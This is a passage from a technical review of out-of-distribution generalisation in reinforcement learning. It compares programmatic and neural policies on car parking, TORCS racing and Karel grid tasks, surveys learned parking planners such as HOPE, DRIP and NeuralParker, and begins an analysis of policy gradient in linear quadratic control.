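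The consequences of a mistake also differ between tasks. In the four tasks where the network generalised, a badly timed push mostly wastes time, and the policy can try again. In the other four, a mistake can end the attempt because the car or flying robot hits something or the pole falls over. A policy that is slightly wrong at every step can therefore be slow on Mountain car but fail completely in a parking space. This explanation fits all eight results, but the benchmarks differ in too many other ways to prove it.

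### Widening the training range

If the network fails because it never saw tight gaps, training on them should help. Inala and colleagues tested this on the car by keeping the test range at 11 to 12 metres and training on gaps from d_min to 13 metres, with d_min set to 13, 12.5, 12, 11.5, 11.2 and 11. These ranges come from their text. The axis labels on their plot run from "[11,13]" to "[11,11]", which doesn't match their description of a training range that gets bigger.

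In the first three settings, the training range includes no test gaps except, at most, the 12-metre endpoint. It covers half of the test range when d_min is 11.5 and 80% when d_min is 11.2. When d_min is 11, it covers the whole test range, so there are no extreme starts left. If the draws are uniform, half of all training episodes at this setting begin with a gap from the test range.

The state machine generalised well for a wide range of these settings. The network's test score rose and then fell as its training range widened. Inala and colleagues trace the fall to a drop in its training score. In some settings, a state machine trained on a narrower range did better in the test than a network trained on the full range.

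The network therefore fails for two different reasons, depending on the training range. When training includes only wide gaps, the network learns to handle them well but fails on the tight gaps missing from its training. When training includes tight gaps too, the network doesn't learn to handle all the starts it trains on. In this second case, the training score does indicate the problem, because the density-ratio bound applies once training covers the whole test range.

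Learning may have become harder because tighter gaps require more strokes, though Inala and colleagues do not investigate the cause. While a policy is exploring, every stroke risks a collision. If it completes each stroke safely with probability 0.9, it gets through 3 strokes in 73% of attempts, 5 in 59% and 10 in 35%. Tight gaps, which make up a growing share of training, therefore give the learner fewer successful episodes to learn from.

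Longer training, or a gradual move from wide gaps to tight ones, might have prevented the decline in the training score. PPO had 10 million steps in the main comparison, and Inala and colleagues do not say whether they gave it more steps or new settings for the wider ranges. Still, the experiment shows that adding harder starts can lower a policy's score on those same starts if the learning method cannot handle them.

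## Retests of the parking result

Inala and colleagues compared the best of five state machines with the best of five neural networks, so their result doesn't show how a typical training run turns out. Amirhossein Rajabpour, Kiarash Aghakasiri, Sandra Zilles and Levi Lelis repeated the parking experiment with more runs and averaged the results, which they reported in June 2025 in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*. In 2026 they published a follow-up on out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, at the machine-learning conference ICML.

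The 2025 retest kept the original ranges of training and test gaps. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 networks, each from its own random seed. The seed determines the random parts of training, such as a network's initial weights, so different seeds can produce very different policies. They trained the networks with DQN, which had done better than PPO in preliminary experiments. DQN requires a finite set of actions, so the car could use only a few evenly spaced control values. They then tested each policy on 100 starts from each range.

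| Measure | State machines (30 seeds) | DQN networks (15 seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on training starts | 26% | 86% |
| Average success on test starts | 16% | 18% |
| Seeds that solved all 100 training starts | 2 | 6 |
| Seeds that solved all 100 test starts | 2 | 0 |

The average state machine failed from about three quarters of the starting states it was trained on, in contrast to the perfect success rate reported in 2020.

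### How the verdict depends on the measure

The networks' average test success is slightly higher than the state machines', at 18% against 16%, but a difference of two percentage points means very little when seeds differ this much. The two perfect state machines contribute almost 7 of the 16 points, and the other 28 average about 10%.

The drop from training to test, however, favors the state machines, which lost 10 percentage points while the networks lost 68. Part of this difference arises because the state machines succeeded from only 26% of their training starts, so they couldn't lose more than 26 points. But they also kept a larger share of their training success, about 62% against 21% for the networks.

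The share of seeds that solved every test start also favours the state machines, but only weakly. If each DQN run also had a 1 in 15 chance of producing a perfect policy, 15 runs would still produce none about 36% of the time. The measure is very strict, since a policy that succeeds from 99% of all possible test starts has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 of them without a failure.

A fourth comparison addresses brittleness more directly. Rajabpour and colleagues call generalization reliable if a policy that learns to solve the training setting also solves the test setting. Two state machines and six networks had perfect training records. Both state machines also solved the test setting, and all six networks failed to. If policy type made no difference, the two successes among these eight policies would both be state machines only 1 time in 28. This is decent evidence for the state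 machines, but it rests on just two successful policies.

All of these measures also average over gap widths. An 18% test score could mean that every network works a little beyond its training range, handling gaps above 11.82 metres and failing on narrower ones. It could also mean that the outcome depends mostly on the seed, with a few networks handling nearly the whole range and the others failing everywhere. A plot of success against gap width, with one line per seed, would show which is the case. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) documents a similar problem outside control. Models with higher accuracy on familiar data often have higher accuracy on shifted data too, but the paper finds coherent subsets of the shifted data where this pattern does not hold.

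### Picking the best of five runs

The 2020 and 2025 results look contradictory, but selection could account for much of the difference. Suppose someone draws five of the 30 state machines at random and keeps the one with the best training score. The chance of drawing at least one of the two perfect ones is

1 − (25 × 24) / (30 × 29) ≈ 31%.

If the draw includes a state machine that solves every test start, its training score gets it selected and published. A draw of five from the 15 networks includes at least one with a perfect training record 96% of the time. Six networks have such a record, but none of them solves every test start. Their average success rate on the test is at most about 45%, because a higher average would require more successes than all 15 networks had in total. Choosing the best of five from the 2025 policies would therefore reproduce the 2020 pattern roughly three times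 in ten, with a state machine that solves every test start and a network that does well only in training.

Selection may be only part of the explanation. The 2020 networks learned with PPO and a different reward, and the state machines may have trained more reliably in the original implementation.

It is reasonable for a designer to keep the best run, since extra runs are easy in a simulator and the car needs only one policy. Averages matter more to someone who can do only one run. But selection helps only if the selection score identifies the right policy. In the retest, the training score identified the two state machines that generalised, whereas six networks tied at 100 out of 100 and their scores didn't indicate how they would do in tighter gaps.

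Other kinds of network also vary like this from seed to seed. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* describes a classification task that a model can learn using either a counting rule or a rule based on hierarchical structure. LSTMs consistently learned the hierarchical rule. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned different rules depending on the seed and the training settings. When several rules fit the training data, a single run can therefore give a misleading idea of what a method usually learns.

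### Slower driving on unseen tracks

Rajabpour and colleagues also retested two other tasks on which programs had beaten networks. When they changed how the networks trained, most of the programs' advantage disappeared in both tasks. These tasks vary the race track or the grid size, and not only where the car or robot starts, so the results are indirect evidence about starting states.

The first is TORCS, a car-racing simulator in which the policy reads 29 sensors and controls steering and acceleration. An earlier method, NDPS, trains a neural driver and then searches for a short, readable program that drives similarly. Its programs handled unseen tracks better than the networks did. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found the same pattern with another method, PROPEL. Networks trained with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, crashed significantly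 more often on new tracks than PROPEL's programs, and decision trees fell in between. Even for the programs, generalization "still leaves much room for improvement", according to the paper.

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the networks crashed because they drove too fast. The usual reward favours speed along the track and penalizes straying from the centre line. On an easy track, a network can get the highest reward by never slowing down, and it then encounters its first sharp bend in the test. Lowering one weight in the reward, β, from 1.0 to 0.5 makes the trained network drive more slowly.

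With β at 1.0, all three seeds crashed on the unseen tracks, while all three NDPS programs finished them. With β at 0.5, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete laps of G-Track-1, the easier training track. Of those 13, 76% finished G-Track-2 and 69% finished E-Road. On Aalborg, the harder training track, only 4 of 15 networks learned to complete laps, but all four finished both of their unseen tracks.

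There were only three seeds for the fast drivers, but if they had shared the slow drivers' success rate on G-Track-2, the chance of all three crashing there would have been about 1%. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation.

The percentages leave out the seeds that never learned the training track. If every seed is counted, about a third of the G-Track-1 networks and a quarter of the Aalborg networks could drive on a given unseen track. Leaving out the failures makes sense for testing whether training success carries over to new tracks, but it hides how many runs a designer would need.

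A little physics shows why slowing down works so well. A car at speed v in a bend of radius r needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. If the tyres can supply at most a, the tightest bend the car can hold has radius

r = v² / a.

A car that drives 20% slower can take a bend with a 36% smaller radius. The slower network may have learned nothing more about sharp bends than the faster one, but it has more time to correct its steering and more grip to spare. Slower driving also lengthens laps, and lap times on the training tracks did rise as β fell.

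Rajabpour and colleagues go further and conjecture that the NDPS and PROPEL programs generalize because their search doesn't optimize the training return very well, and that better-optimized programs would crash too. The β experiment supports part of this by showing that speed matters for networks. Testing the rest would require comparing programs and networks with equal lap times on the training track. If they crashed equally often on other tracks, speed would explain the programs' advantage.

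Besides caution, adaptation can help a neural driver generalise. Grooten (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, trained a single policy to race in Gran Turismo 7 and reports that it performed reliably in vehicles it had never driven. The policy receives no description of the vehicle at test time, so it has to adapt from its recent experience. The result doesn't show that such a policy could handle an unfamiliar track, because the shift was in the vehicle.

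### Local observations on larger grids

Karel is a simulated robot that moves around a grid, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. An earlier method, LEAPS, wrote programs for Karel using grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 cells, and these programs did better than neural networks on grids of 100 by 100. But the inputs differed, since the programs could check only the cells next to the robot, while one of the networks received the whole grid as an image.

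Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small, fully connected network the same kind of local view that the programs had, plus the robot's last action. The network needs the last action because different situations can look the same locally. On a staircase, for example, the robot's surroundings may look identical on the way up and on the way down, but its last action shows which way it was going.

In four of the five tasks (climbing stairs, escaping a maze and two tasks about placing markers), this network got a perfect average return on the 100 by 100 grid over 30 seeds. In the fifth, Harvester, its return fell from 0.59 on the small grid to 0.04 on the large one. The large-grid test allowed 10,000 steps for 10,000 cells. If the robot needs one step to enter a cell and another to pick up its marker, even a perfect sweep would run out of time about halfway, though its return would still be far above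 0.04.

Karel's local view consists of four yes-or-no readings: whether the way is clear ahead, to the left and to the right, and whether there is a marker in the current cell. That makes 16 possible views, or 80 combinations when each is paired with the previous action, which is one of five. A small grid can produce practically all the combinations that matter on a large one, so the network's input at each step stays within the training support even though the large grid is outside it. A network that has learned the right action for each combination, as in "follow the right-hand wall", can repeat the same behaviour on a grid of any size.

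A network that sees the whole grid can in principle use the same rule, but it can also learn the wall positions in small mazes, and training doesn't favor the rule. An LSTM with the local view also did poorly, but because it often failed to learn even the small problems, possibly because recurrent networks are harder to train than a network that receives its last action as input.

Better tuning may also have contributed. Rajabpour and colleagues tried 216 combinations of training settings with three seeds each, chose the one with the highest average return, and then used it to train with 30 new seeds. They mention four other combinations that also gave perfect generalisation on most of the tasks. The result shows that a simple network can generalise to much larger grids, but not that it would do so with arbitrary settings.

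### What changed for parking in 2026

Neither remedy had fixed the parking networks by June 2025, when Rajabpour and colleagues wrote that they could not find a neural policy that generalised reliably in this task. They concluded that programs did slightly better but that both kinds of policy struggled. The abstract of *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* is more favourable to networks. It says that across TORCS, Karel and Parking, neural policies with a few modifications, including sparse observations and cautious rewards, "can match or exceed" programmatic ones.

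The abstract gives no parking figures, and the paper's project page presents results for TORCS, Karel and a new maze task but none for parking. The new claim could be true without any improvement in the policies if it refers to average test success, on which the 2025 networks already exceeded the state machines by two points. If it refers to the share of seeds that solve every test start, it would require networks that the 2025 experiments did not produce. The change of verdict is therefore less informative without the measure and the number of seeds.

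There was plenty of room for improvement in the 2025 setup, because the parking reward was far from cautious. If T is the maximum number of steps in an episode, the network earned 2T for getting out and lost 2T for an unsafe action, which also ended the episode. At every other step it received

−(2 · |x distance to the exit| + |y distance to the exit|) − 1.

Without discounting, a car that never gets out loses more than 2T over a full episode if its weighted distance from the exit averages more than 1, so it would have scored higher by crashing at once. Like the networks' reward in 2020, this reward penalizes distance at every step, which favours speed over safety margins.

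Sparse observations could also help with parking, but the choice of readings matters a great deal. The distances to the car in front and the car behind add up to the free space, so in every tight gap a network that receives both gets a combination it never received in training, even if each distance on its own is familiar. The state machine avoids this problem because each of its switching conditions uses a single quantity. A network that received only its last action and the distance in its direction of travel would have much the same advantage, but it would still need a way to tell when it can leave the space.

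### Expressivity and discoverability

*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* explains the results on all three benchmarks with two conditions. A representation, such as a network or a programming language, allows generalization if it can express a policy that generalizes (expressivity) and the learning algorithm can find that policy (discoverability). According to the paper, both programs and networks met the first condition in these benchmarks, but the networks needed changes in training to meet the second.

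A learned policy that generalises must have been expressible, and the algorithm must have found it. These conditions are hard to dispute when stated this broadly, but they are more useful for diagnosing failures. Two state machines parked perfectly, so the state-machine language can express a solution, and the other 28 failed because the search didn't find one. The evidence for the networks is less direct. In 2025 Rajabpour and colleagues argued that an LSTM could represent the solution, and that even a decision tree could if its inputs included the last action. That's very plausible, but none of their trained networks demonstrated it. Training a network to copy a perfect state machine in gaps from 11 to 13.5 metres would test this directly. If the network succeeded, that would show that it can express the solution.

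Most of the difficulty lies in the second condition, finding the policy. A stronger or longer search would not necessarily succeed, because the six networks with perfect training scores had no measurable room to improve on the training starts. Success depends on which of the many policies that fit those starts the algorithm tends to pick. In TORCS, a stronger search may even do harm, since the policy that earns the most on the training track drives too fast elsewhere.

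The two conditions also interact, because a network with fewer inputs is less expressive and can't represent rules that depend on the removed ones. In Karel this helped, since many of the lost rules worked only on small grids. The ideal set of policies is therefore large enough to contain a good rule but small enough to exclude most of the bad rules that fit the training starts. Choosing such a set is hard without already knowing something about the test.

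The best evidence that discoverability is a separate factor comes from experiments that keep the type of policy fixed and change the search. The comparison of two β values in TORCS does this for networks, and PROPEL does it for programs. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* reports that PROPEL runs starting from a DDPG-trained network failed on several tracks, while runs starting from a very simple handwritten program often finished the challenging ones. *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (2024) compares editing programs directly with searching a learned numerical space whose points represent programs. The direct search did better, which the paper attributes to how the neighbours of each candidate relate to its reward. So even when a good program exists, the way a search moves between candidates affects whether it finds it.

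Rajabpour and colleagues also proposed a task that should favour programs. Their sparse maze has corridors two cells wide, so following a wall no longer works well, and the robot must remember where it has been to find the shortest path. A recurrent network averaged a return of only 0.09 on the 20 by 20 training mazes and 0.11 on 100 by 100 mazes. FunSearch, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well, found breadth-first search after 21 rounds. This standard algorithm explores a maze outward from the start, keeping a queue of cells to visit, and it solved both sizes perfectly.

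The comparison has a flaw much like the one they criticized in the Karel experiments. They introduce the task with a robot that can sense only the cells around it, but the winning program reads the full map of walls and the goal's location, then plans the whole route before moving. The language model had also very probably seen breadth-first search in its training, so the search for a program didn't start from scratch. The network failed even in the training mazes, so it hadn't learned the task at all. The experiment shows that a program with a map can solve these mazes, but it doesn't show that a network with the same map would fail.

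*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong et al., 2026) provides better evidence that neural models can fail on longer problems. Tong et al. trained language models to find shortest paths. The models did well on maps they had never seen but consistently failed when the paths got longer. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but did not extend the range of problems the models could solve, and extra computation at test time did not fix their failures on long paths either. A tighter parking gap is also a shift to longer problems, because leaving it takes more strokes.

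## Parking planners trained for narrow and varied spaces

The car in the 2020 benchmark had to drive out of a gap between two others. Parking systems mostly do the reverse and move a car into a chosen space. The two tasks are closely related, because a slow car can follow any path out of a space in reverse to get into it. But a planner for real cars has to handle many kinds of space, obstacles anywhere, and starts many metres away, any of which can fall outside the training range.

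### A learned policy with a geometric finish

*HOPE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) combined a learned policy with Reeds-Shepp curves. A Reeds-Shepp curve is the shortest path between two positions for a car that can reverse and has a minimum turning radius. It consists of straight lines and arcs of the tightest possible turn, and is always one of 48 types, so a computer can quickly calculate the candidates and compare their lengths. The calculation ignores obstacles, so HOPE checks the two shortest curves for collisions.

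If the car is within 10 metres of its target and one of these curves is free of collisions, the car follows that curve. Otherwise the learned policy picks a speed and a steering angle, which the car holds for half a second. The policy therefore only has to bring the car to a place from which a simple curve can reach the target. The same rule applies during training, where it gives the policy some early successes to learn from.

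HOPE also has an action mask, which removes moves that would cause a collision. The planner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in 120 directions, up to 10 metres away. It compares these distances with a precomputed table of the area that the car sweeps at each steering angle and speed. This gives f(a), the share of a full step that the car could safely take with action a. The planner then picks actions with probability

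P(a) proportional to π(a) · f(a),

where π(a) is the policy's own preference. Suppose the policy prefers left to right by 0.6 to 0.4, but the car can safely take only 10% of a full step to the left. The products are 0.06 and 0.40, so the planner now goes right 87% of the time. The mask also cuts the speed of the chosen move to the safe limit.

Jiang and colleagues ranked scenes as normal, complex or extreme, drawing on an international and a Chinese standard for parking systems. Their simulated car is 4.69 metres long. A parallel space has at least 1.17 metres of spare length at the normal level, 0.94 at the complex level and 0.60 at the extreme level. A perpendicular space has at least 0.85 metres of spare width at the normal level and 0.40 at the complex level, and has no extreme level. Other obstacles may be closer at the harder levels, and a start more than 15 metres from the target makes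 a scene complex. Reducing the spare length from 1.17 metres to 0.60 about doubles the number of strokes, by the rough count used for the 2020 car.

### Training with and without the hard scenes

HOPE trained for 100,000 episodes on randomly generated scenes of every level and on scenes from a drone recording of a real car park. The tests used 2,000 trials for each type of scene. No test scene appeared in training, but the same procedure generated both sets, so most of the results are for new scenes within the training range. One experiment tested outside that range by training only on normal scenes. The table gives success rates in percent for the version of HOPE that learns with SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous actions. Hybrid A* is a widely used non-learning planner that searches through sequences of short drivable moves.

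| Test scenes | Reeds-Shepp alone | Hybrid A* | HOPE, normal scenes only | HOPE, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular, normal | 36.9 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Perpendicular, complex | 30.4 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Parallel, normal | 10.4 | 90.2 | 97.6 | 99.7 |
| Parallel, complex | 1.5 | 60.2 | 91.1 | 99.4 |
| Parallel, extreme | 0.3 | 16.8 | 77.6 | 97.5 |
| Recorded car park, normal | 4.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 99.4 |
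| Recorded car park, complex | 0.1 | 85.6 | 60.3 | 98.0 |

Leaving out the harder levels raised the failure rate in extreme parallel scenes from 2.5% to 22.4%. With PPO instead of SAC, it rose from 5.8% to 35.4%. The policy trained on normal scenes still had the mask and the geometric finish, but they did not make up for the missing training.

A scene's difficulty level is a poor guide to how far it lies from the training data. The policy trained on normal scenes succeeded in every complex perpendicular scene from the generator but in only 60.3% of the complex recorded scenes, even though all the recorded scenes are also perpendicular. The recorded scenes start somewhere along the paths that real drivers took, so long approaches may have caused the failures, but Jiang and colleagues don't test this. Adding complex scenes to the training raised the success rate in the complex recorded scenes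 to 95.4%.

Training on harder scenes did not make HOPE worse at easy ones. The 2020 neural network, by contrast, performed worse even in training when its range of gaps grew. HOPE's mask and curves probably explain much of the difference, because they let the learner succeed in scenes where trial and error alone rarely works. Without them, SAC succeeded in only 18.9% of extreme parallel scenes and 33.7% of normal ones.

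### Two successors from 2025

*RL-OGM-Parking* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps HOPE's combination of SAC, mask and Reeds-Shepp curves but changes the input. Its planner reads an occupancy grid, a map of free and occupied cells that software builds from lidar (laser distance measurements). A grid looks much the same in a simulator and in a garage, so this change mainly guards against a shift in observation. Training used 20 parallel and 50 perpendicular generated scenes, plus maps of several real underground garages.

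The other successor, DRIP, deals with imprecise actions. A reinforcement-learning policy usually draws its action from a bell curve, and in a tight space part of that curve covers bad moves. In *A Diffusion-Refined Planner with Reinforcement Learning Priors for Space-Constrained Parking*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a diffusion model, a network that turns noisy data into clean data in small steps. The model refines an action drawn from the policy in five steps. They trained it on 158,706 choices from the policy's own successful runs in 7,000 scenes. Starts from which the policy always failed contributed nothing to these data, so the refinement probably makes existing manoeuvres more precise rather than teaching new ones.

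Both groups compared their planners with Hybrid A* and plain reinforcement learning. The SAC planner in the DRIP rows was trained using HOPE's procedure. All figures are success rates in percent.

| Planner and test scenes | Hybrid A* | SAC | New planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-OGM-Parking, normal | 79.27 | 53.46 | 99.33 |
| RL-OGM-Parking, complex | 81.8 | 37.5 | 97.7 |
| RL-OGM-Parking, real garage maps | 77.6 | 23.1 | 87.2 |
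| DRIP, normal | 82.5 | 92.9 | 96.8 |
| DRIP, medium | 74.3 | 85.5 | 92.0 |
| DRIP, hard | 6.0 | 43.2 | 65.9 |

DRIP's test used 700 scenes that were not in training, with ten runs in each, but they came from the same three difficulty levels as the training scenes, so the test did not go beyond the training range. RL-OGM-Parking's test scenes came from the same two collections as its training scenes, and the paper doesn't state whether any maps were kept out of training, so readers can't tell whether the test scenes were new.

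The SAC planner's 43.2% in hard scenes is far below HOPE's 97.5% in extreme ones, but the test conditions also differed. HOPE allowed 200 steps per episode, while the DRIP test allowed 50 and used a different simulated car. In one of three scenes that the DRIP group rebuilt from lidar scans of real garages, the reinforcement-learning planner failed all five attempts after an average of 51 steps, which suggests that it ran out of time rather than hitting something. DRIP succeeded in four of five attempts there. Shortening the episode can thus remove a start from a policy's success set, even when the policy and the scene stay the same.

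RL-OGM-Parking also drove a real car in an underground garage, with 20 attempts in each of three scenes. It succeeded in all 20 at a perpendicular space after a long approach, 17 at a parallel space, and 12 at a space in a narrow dead end. The dead end took 8.5 gear changes on average, compared with one in each of the other two scenes. Twelve successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The test also doesn't separate the effect of an unfamiliar start from the effect of a longer and more delicate task.

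### An open car park as an extreme start

*Adapting Reinforcement Learning for Path Planning in Constrained Parking Scenarios* (Tao, Paparusso and colleagues, January 2026) describes a planner from Bosch Research that does not use a geometric method to finish the manoeuvre. The group trained it with PPO on ParkBench, their collection of 51 layouts from real-world data. The car has to reverse into a space in every layout, and most of the layouts leave it very little room. To succeed, it must stop within 0.2 metres and 3 degrees of the target.

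Each basic command moves the car 8 centimetres or turns its wheels on the spot. The planner's paths average 19.2 metres, so a typical one takes at least 240 commands, and a sequence that long is unlikely to park the car if it is chosen by random exploration. Tao and colleagues used action chunking, which means the policy issues four commands at a time. This cuts the 240 decisions to 60 while still letting the car steer finely. Without chunking, the planner tended to oscillate, averaging 53.4 changes of direction per path, compared with 4.3 with chunking.

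The reward is +3 for reaching the target and −3 for a collision or for straying too far, with small penalties for idling, elapsed time and changes of direction. Getting closer to the target earns no reward, so a policy that never arrives has little to learn from. Tao and colleagues therefore designed a training curriculum by hand, with eight stages of increasing difficulty. Episodes start close to the target in the first stage, then farther away and with more varied headings in later stages. The last stage uses the starting positions logged in the original data. The time limit grows from 100 to 1,000 steps over the curriculum.

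ParkBench stores obstacles only as outlines, so a car placed at random could start behind a wall, with no way to reach the space. Tao and colleagues avoided this by driving the simulated car out of its target space and using the places it reached as starting positions, so a path back exists. From the third stage onwards, they replaced the car's heading with a random one that causes no collision. These starts are less certain to be solvable, because a car can fit somewhere without being able to manoeuvre out.

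The finished planner succeeded in 47 of the 51 layouts (92.2%). It succeeded in 32 without chunking and in almost none without the curriculum. Hybrid A* succeeded in 24 with the best of twelve settings. But the planner's last training stage used the same layouts and logged starts as the test, and the paper describes no separate test set. The 92.2% is therefore a training score. It shows that the method can learn 51 difficult tasks, but it is weak evidence of how the planner would perform in a new layout.

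Tao and colleagues tested how well the policy generalises to other scenes. Its success rate stayed above 90% in tight scenes but dropped in open ones, though they don't say by how much. They hypothesise that training contained too few empty scenes.

An open car park is about the easiest place to park. With no obstacles, a Reeds-Shepp curve solves the task, so any failure there is due to the policy. But an open scene was an extreme start for this policy, because it had trained only in the 51 layouts. A new tight layout was technically an extreme start too, but it was similar enough to the training layouts for the policy to cope. A planner that handles the hardest spaces can therefore still fail in easier ones, and testing it only on the hardest would miss those failures.

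The hypothesis is plausible, since the network bases its decisions on nearby obstacle points and an open scene has very few. Another possibility is that the car wanders further in the open and reaches positions that walls had always blocked. Tao and colleagues plan to add empty scenes to the curriculum, but if that fixed the problem, it would support both explanations. Training the policy on more varied starts within the tight layouts would add no open space, so if that did not help, it would favour the first explanation.

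HOPE did not show this weakness in its tests. It was trained on normal and extreme scenes together, and the geometric method it uses to finish a path works best where there is room.

The eight stages suit reversing into a space and, according to Tao and colleagues, don't transfer cleanly to parallel parking. A curriculum isn't always necessary. In *NeuralParker*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a newer hybrid planner with and without a curriculum that ordered starts by driving distance from the target. The planner succeeded 97.4% of the time with the curriculum and 96.9% without it, a difference well within the variation between training runs, although the curriculum gave better paths. NeuralParker chooses arcs of up to 10 metres at a time and can complete a manoeuvre with a geometric curve, so even a poor policy sometimes reaches the target. The Bosch planner, with its 8-centimetre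 commands and no geometric help, needed the early stages to reach the target at all.

### What geometry contributes in an unfamiliar layout

Reeds-Shepp curves alone solved 0.3% of HOPE's extreme parallel scenes. In a tight space, then, the curves can take over only after the learned policy has manoeuvred the car into a suitable position, which it may never do in an unfamiliar layout. When Jiang and colleagues let the curves take over only within 1 metre of the target instead of 10, the SAC version's success rate barely changed in extreme scenes (97.8% against 97.5%) but fell from 98.0% to 89.1% in complex recorded scenes. That drop is larger than the effect of under 5% that they report in the text.

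The mask seems to matter more. When Jiang and colleagues stopped applying it to the policy's output, success in extreme scenes fell from 97.5% to 23.4% with SAC and from 94.2% to 62.4% with PPO. These planners had trained on every level, so the numbers don't measure how much the mask helps in an unfamiliar layout. Jiang and colleagues don't report the test that would measure this, which is to train a planner on normal scenes and run it on extreme ones without the mask. The mask would probably still work in unfamiliar layouts, though, because it uses the measured distances and involves no learning.

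If it does, a policy that fails with the mask can stall or shuttle back and forth until time runs out, but it should rarely choose a move that hits something. In HOPE's tests on a real vehicle, the car drove off only once the planner had found a complete, collision-free path to the target. A planning failure in that setup leaves the car waiting, which is much better than colliding, as the 2020 network did in tight gaps.

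NeuralParker's benchmark is a harder test of unfamiliar layouts. Its 81 training scenes and 27 test scenes have different structures, though both sets cover the same categories of distance, parking type and difficulty. Wang and colleagues tested an adapted version of HOPE on it, keeping the mask and the Reeds-Shepp curves. On average, both planners succeeded in the same 71.3% of test episodes, and NeuralParker failed in only 2.6%, so the adapted HOPE succeeded in between 71% and 74% and failed in the rest despite the mask and curves. The unfamiliar structures may not be the only reason, because this version trained for only 10,000 episodes, a tenth of the original number, and couldn't back off after a collision as the original could.

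In another experiment, the first stage of a hybrid planner shifted the starting states for the second. Hybrid A* drove the car to within 10 metres of the target, and a learned planner took over from there without retraining. NeuralParker succeeded in 96.9% of episodes after this handover, but the adapted HOPE succeeded in only 68.6% and changed direction about seven times per path. Hybrid A* had left the car in positions that were reasonable on the map but awkward for the learned policy to continue from.

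The main planner can also be geometric. Wang and colleagues used a learned path to guide where Hybrid A* searches first, without ruling out any of its other options. If the learned path is useless in a strange layout, the search takes longer but can still find a solution. The team compared the methods on 47 difficult clips recorded by delivery vehicles at a working site in Beijing, and checked the resulting paths in simulation. A simpler version of NeuralParker succeeded in 60%, Hybrid A* in 67% and the guided search in 72%. The last two differ by only two or three clips, so the ranking is tentative.

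The learned planner scored 93% on those clips when the check treated the vehicle as a single point, as its training had done, and 60% when the check covered the whole body. No choice of training starts would have fixed that drop, because the training never penalised a path on which a corner of the vehicle hit an obstacle.

### Failures by starting layout

*Timed Rule-Based Supervision of an End-to-End Autonomous Parking Policy* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the failures of a policy that learned by imitation to park from camera images. The policy was trained on the even-numbered spaces of one simulated car park and tested on 16 odd-numbered spaces, with four attempts from each of six starting positions per space. It succeeded in 327 of the 384 attempts (85.16%).

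Some failures had recognisable causes. The policy often drove out of the car park when the target was the first space in either of two rows and the car started facing outwards. It also braked late and hit things next to streetlights, where it had not trained on any spaces. This fits the more general point in *Learning Reliable Parking Policies via Offline Reinforcement Learning with Quantized Action Representations* (2026) that the reliability of imitation planners depends on how well the training data cover rare configurations. *SEG-Parking* (Yang, Peng and Ma, 2025) also warns that imitation can pick up misleading correlations.

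Gao and colleagues then wrote rules that override the policy where they had seen it fail, for example by braking and reversing near the edge of the car park. Success rose to 375 of 384 attempts (97.66%). They based these rules on failures in that same car park, and the boundary rule contains a fixed map coordinate, so the result shows that a designer can patch known failures in a known place, which is all they claim.

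None of these papers gives a similar breakdown for a production parking system. The Bosch planner has run on a test vehicle, but the group has published no results from those runs. The clips from the Beijing delivery site come from vehicles in daily use, but Wang and colleagues pool them into one success rate per planner.

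## Linear control: what the training starts leave undetermined

As the parking retests showed, policies that fit the same training starts can behave differently from other starts. In a linear system, a few lines of algebra show which controllers are optimal on the training starts, which of these gradient descent reaches, and how well that controller performs from other starts.

### The linear quadratic regulator

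The linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, is a standard problem in control theory. The state x is a list of D numbers, such as positions and speeds measured from a target, and the action u is another list of numbers. The system moves according to

next x = A x + B u,

where the matrix A describes what the system does by itself and the matrix B describes the effect of the action. Each step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The first term grows with the square of the distance from the target and the second with the square of the effort, while the matrices Q and R set the weights. The controller is a matrix K, and its action is u = Kx.

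If episodes have no time limit, a single matrix K gives the best action from every state. An engineer who knows A and B can calculate it. Policy gradient instead starts from some K and repeatedly changes its entries in the direction that most reduces the loss on the training episodes.

A linear controller's response to the state (2, 3) is twice its response to (1, 0) plus three times its response to (0, 1). Its responses to a few states therefore determine its response to every state in their span, which is the set of states one can build by scaling and adding them. If the training starts span the whole state space, the responses to them determine K completely. If they don't, some nonzero matrices map every training start to zero. Adding one of these matrices to K leaves the first action from every training start unchanged but can change the first action from other starts.

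Most theory excludes this case by assumption. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2018) proved that gradient descent finds the best K, even though the cost isn't convex in K. The gradient is a product of two matrices, one of which sums x·xᵀ over the states the current controller visits. If those states leave out a direction, the gradient can be zero while K is still far from optimal. Fazel and colleagues rule this out by drawing random starts that span the space, and they note that random disturbances during the episode would also work. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability* (2025) describes random starts as a widely adopted assumption in recent work.

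*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and studies what gradient descent does with the directions that the training starts leave out. Implicit bias is an algorithm's tendency to reach particular solutions among those that fit the training data equally well.

### One training start, two systems

Two coordinates are enough to show the main result. Let the action add directly to the next state, so that

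next x = (A + K) x,

and let the cost of an episode be the sum of the squared length of x at steps 0, 1 and 2. Actions cost nothing, K starts at zero, and every training episode begins at (1, 0). The best controller is K = −A, which takes every state to zero in one step. From a start of length 1 it costs 1, because the start itself always counts.

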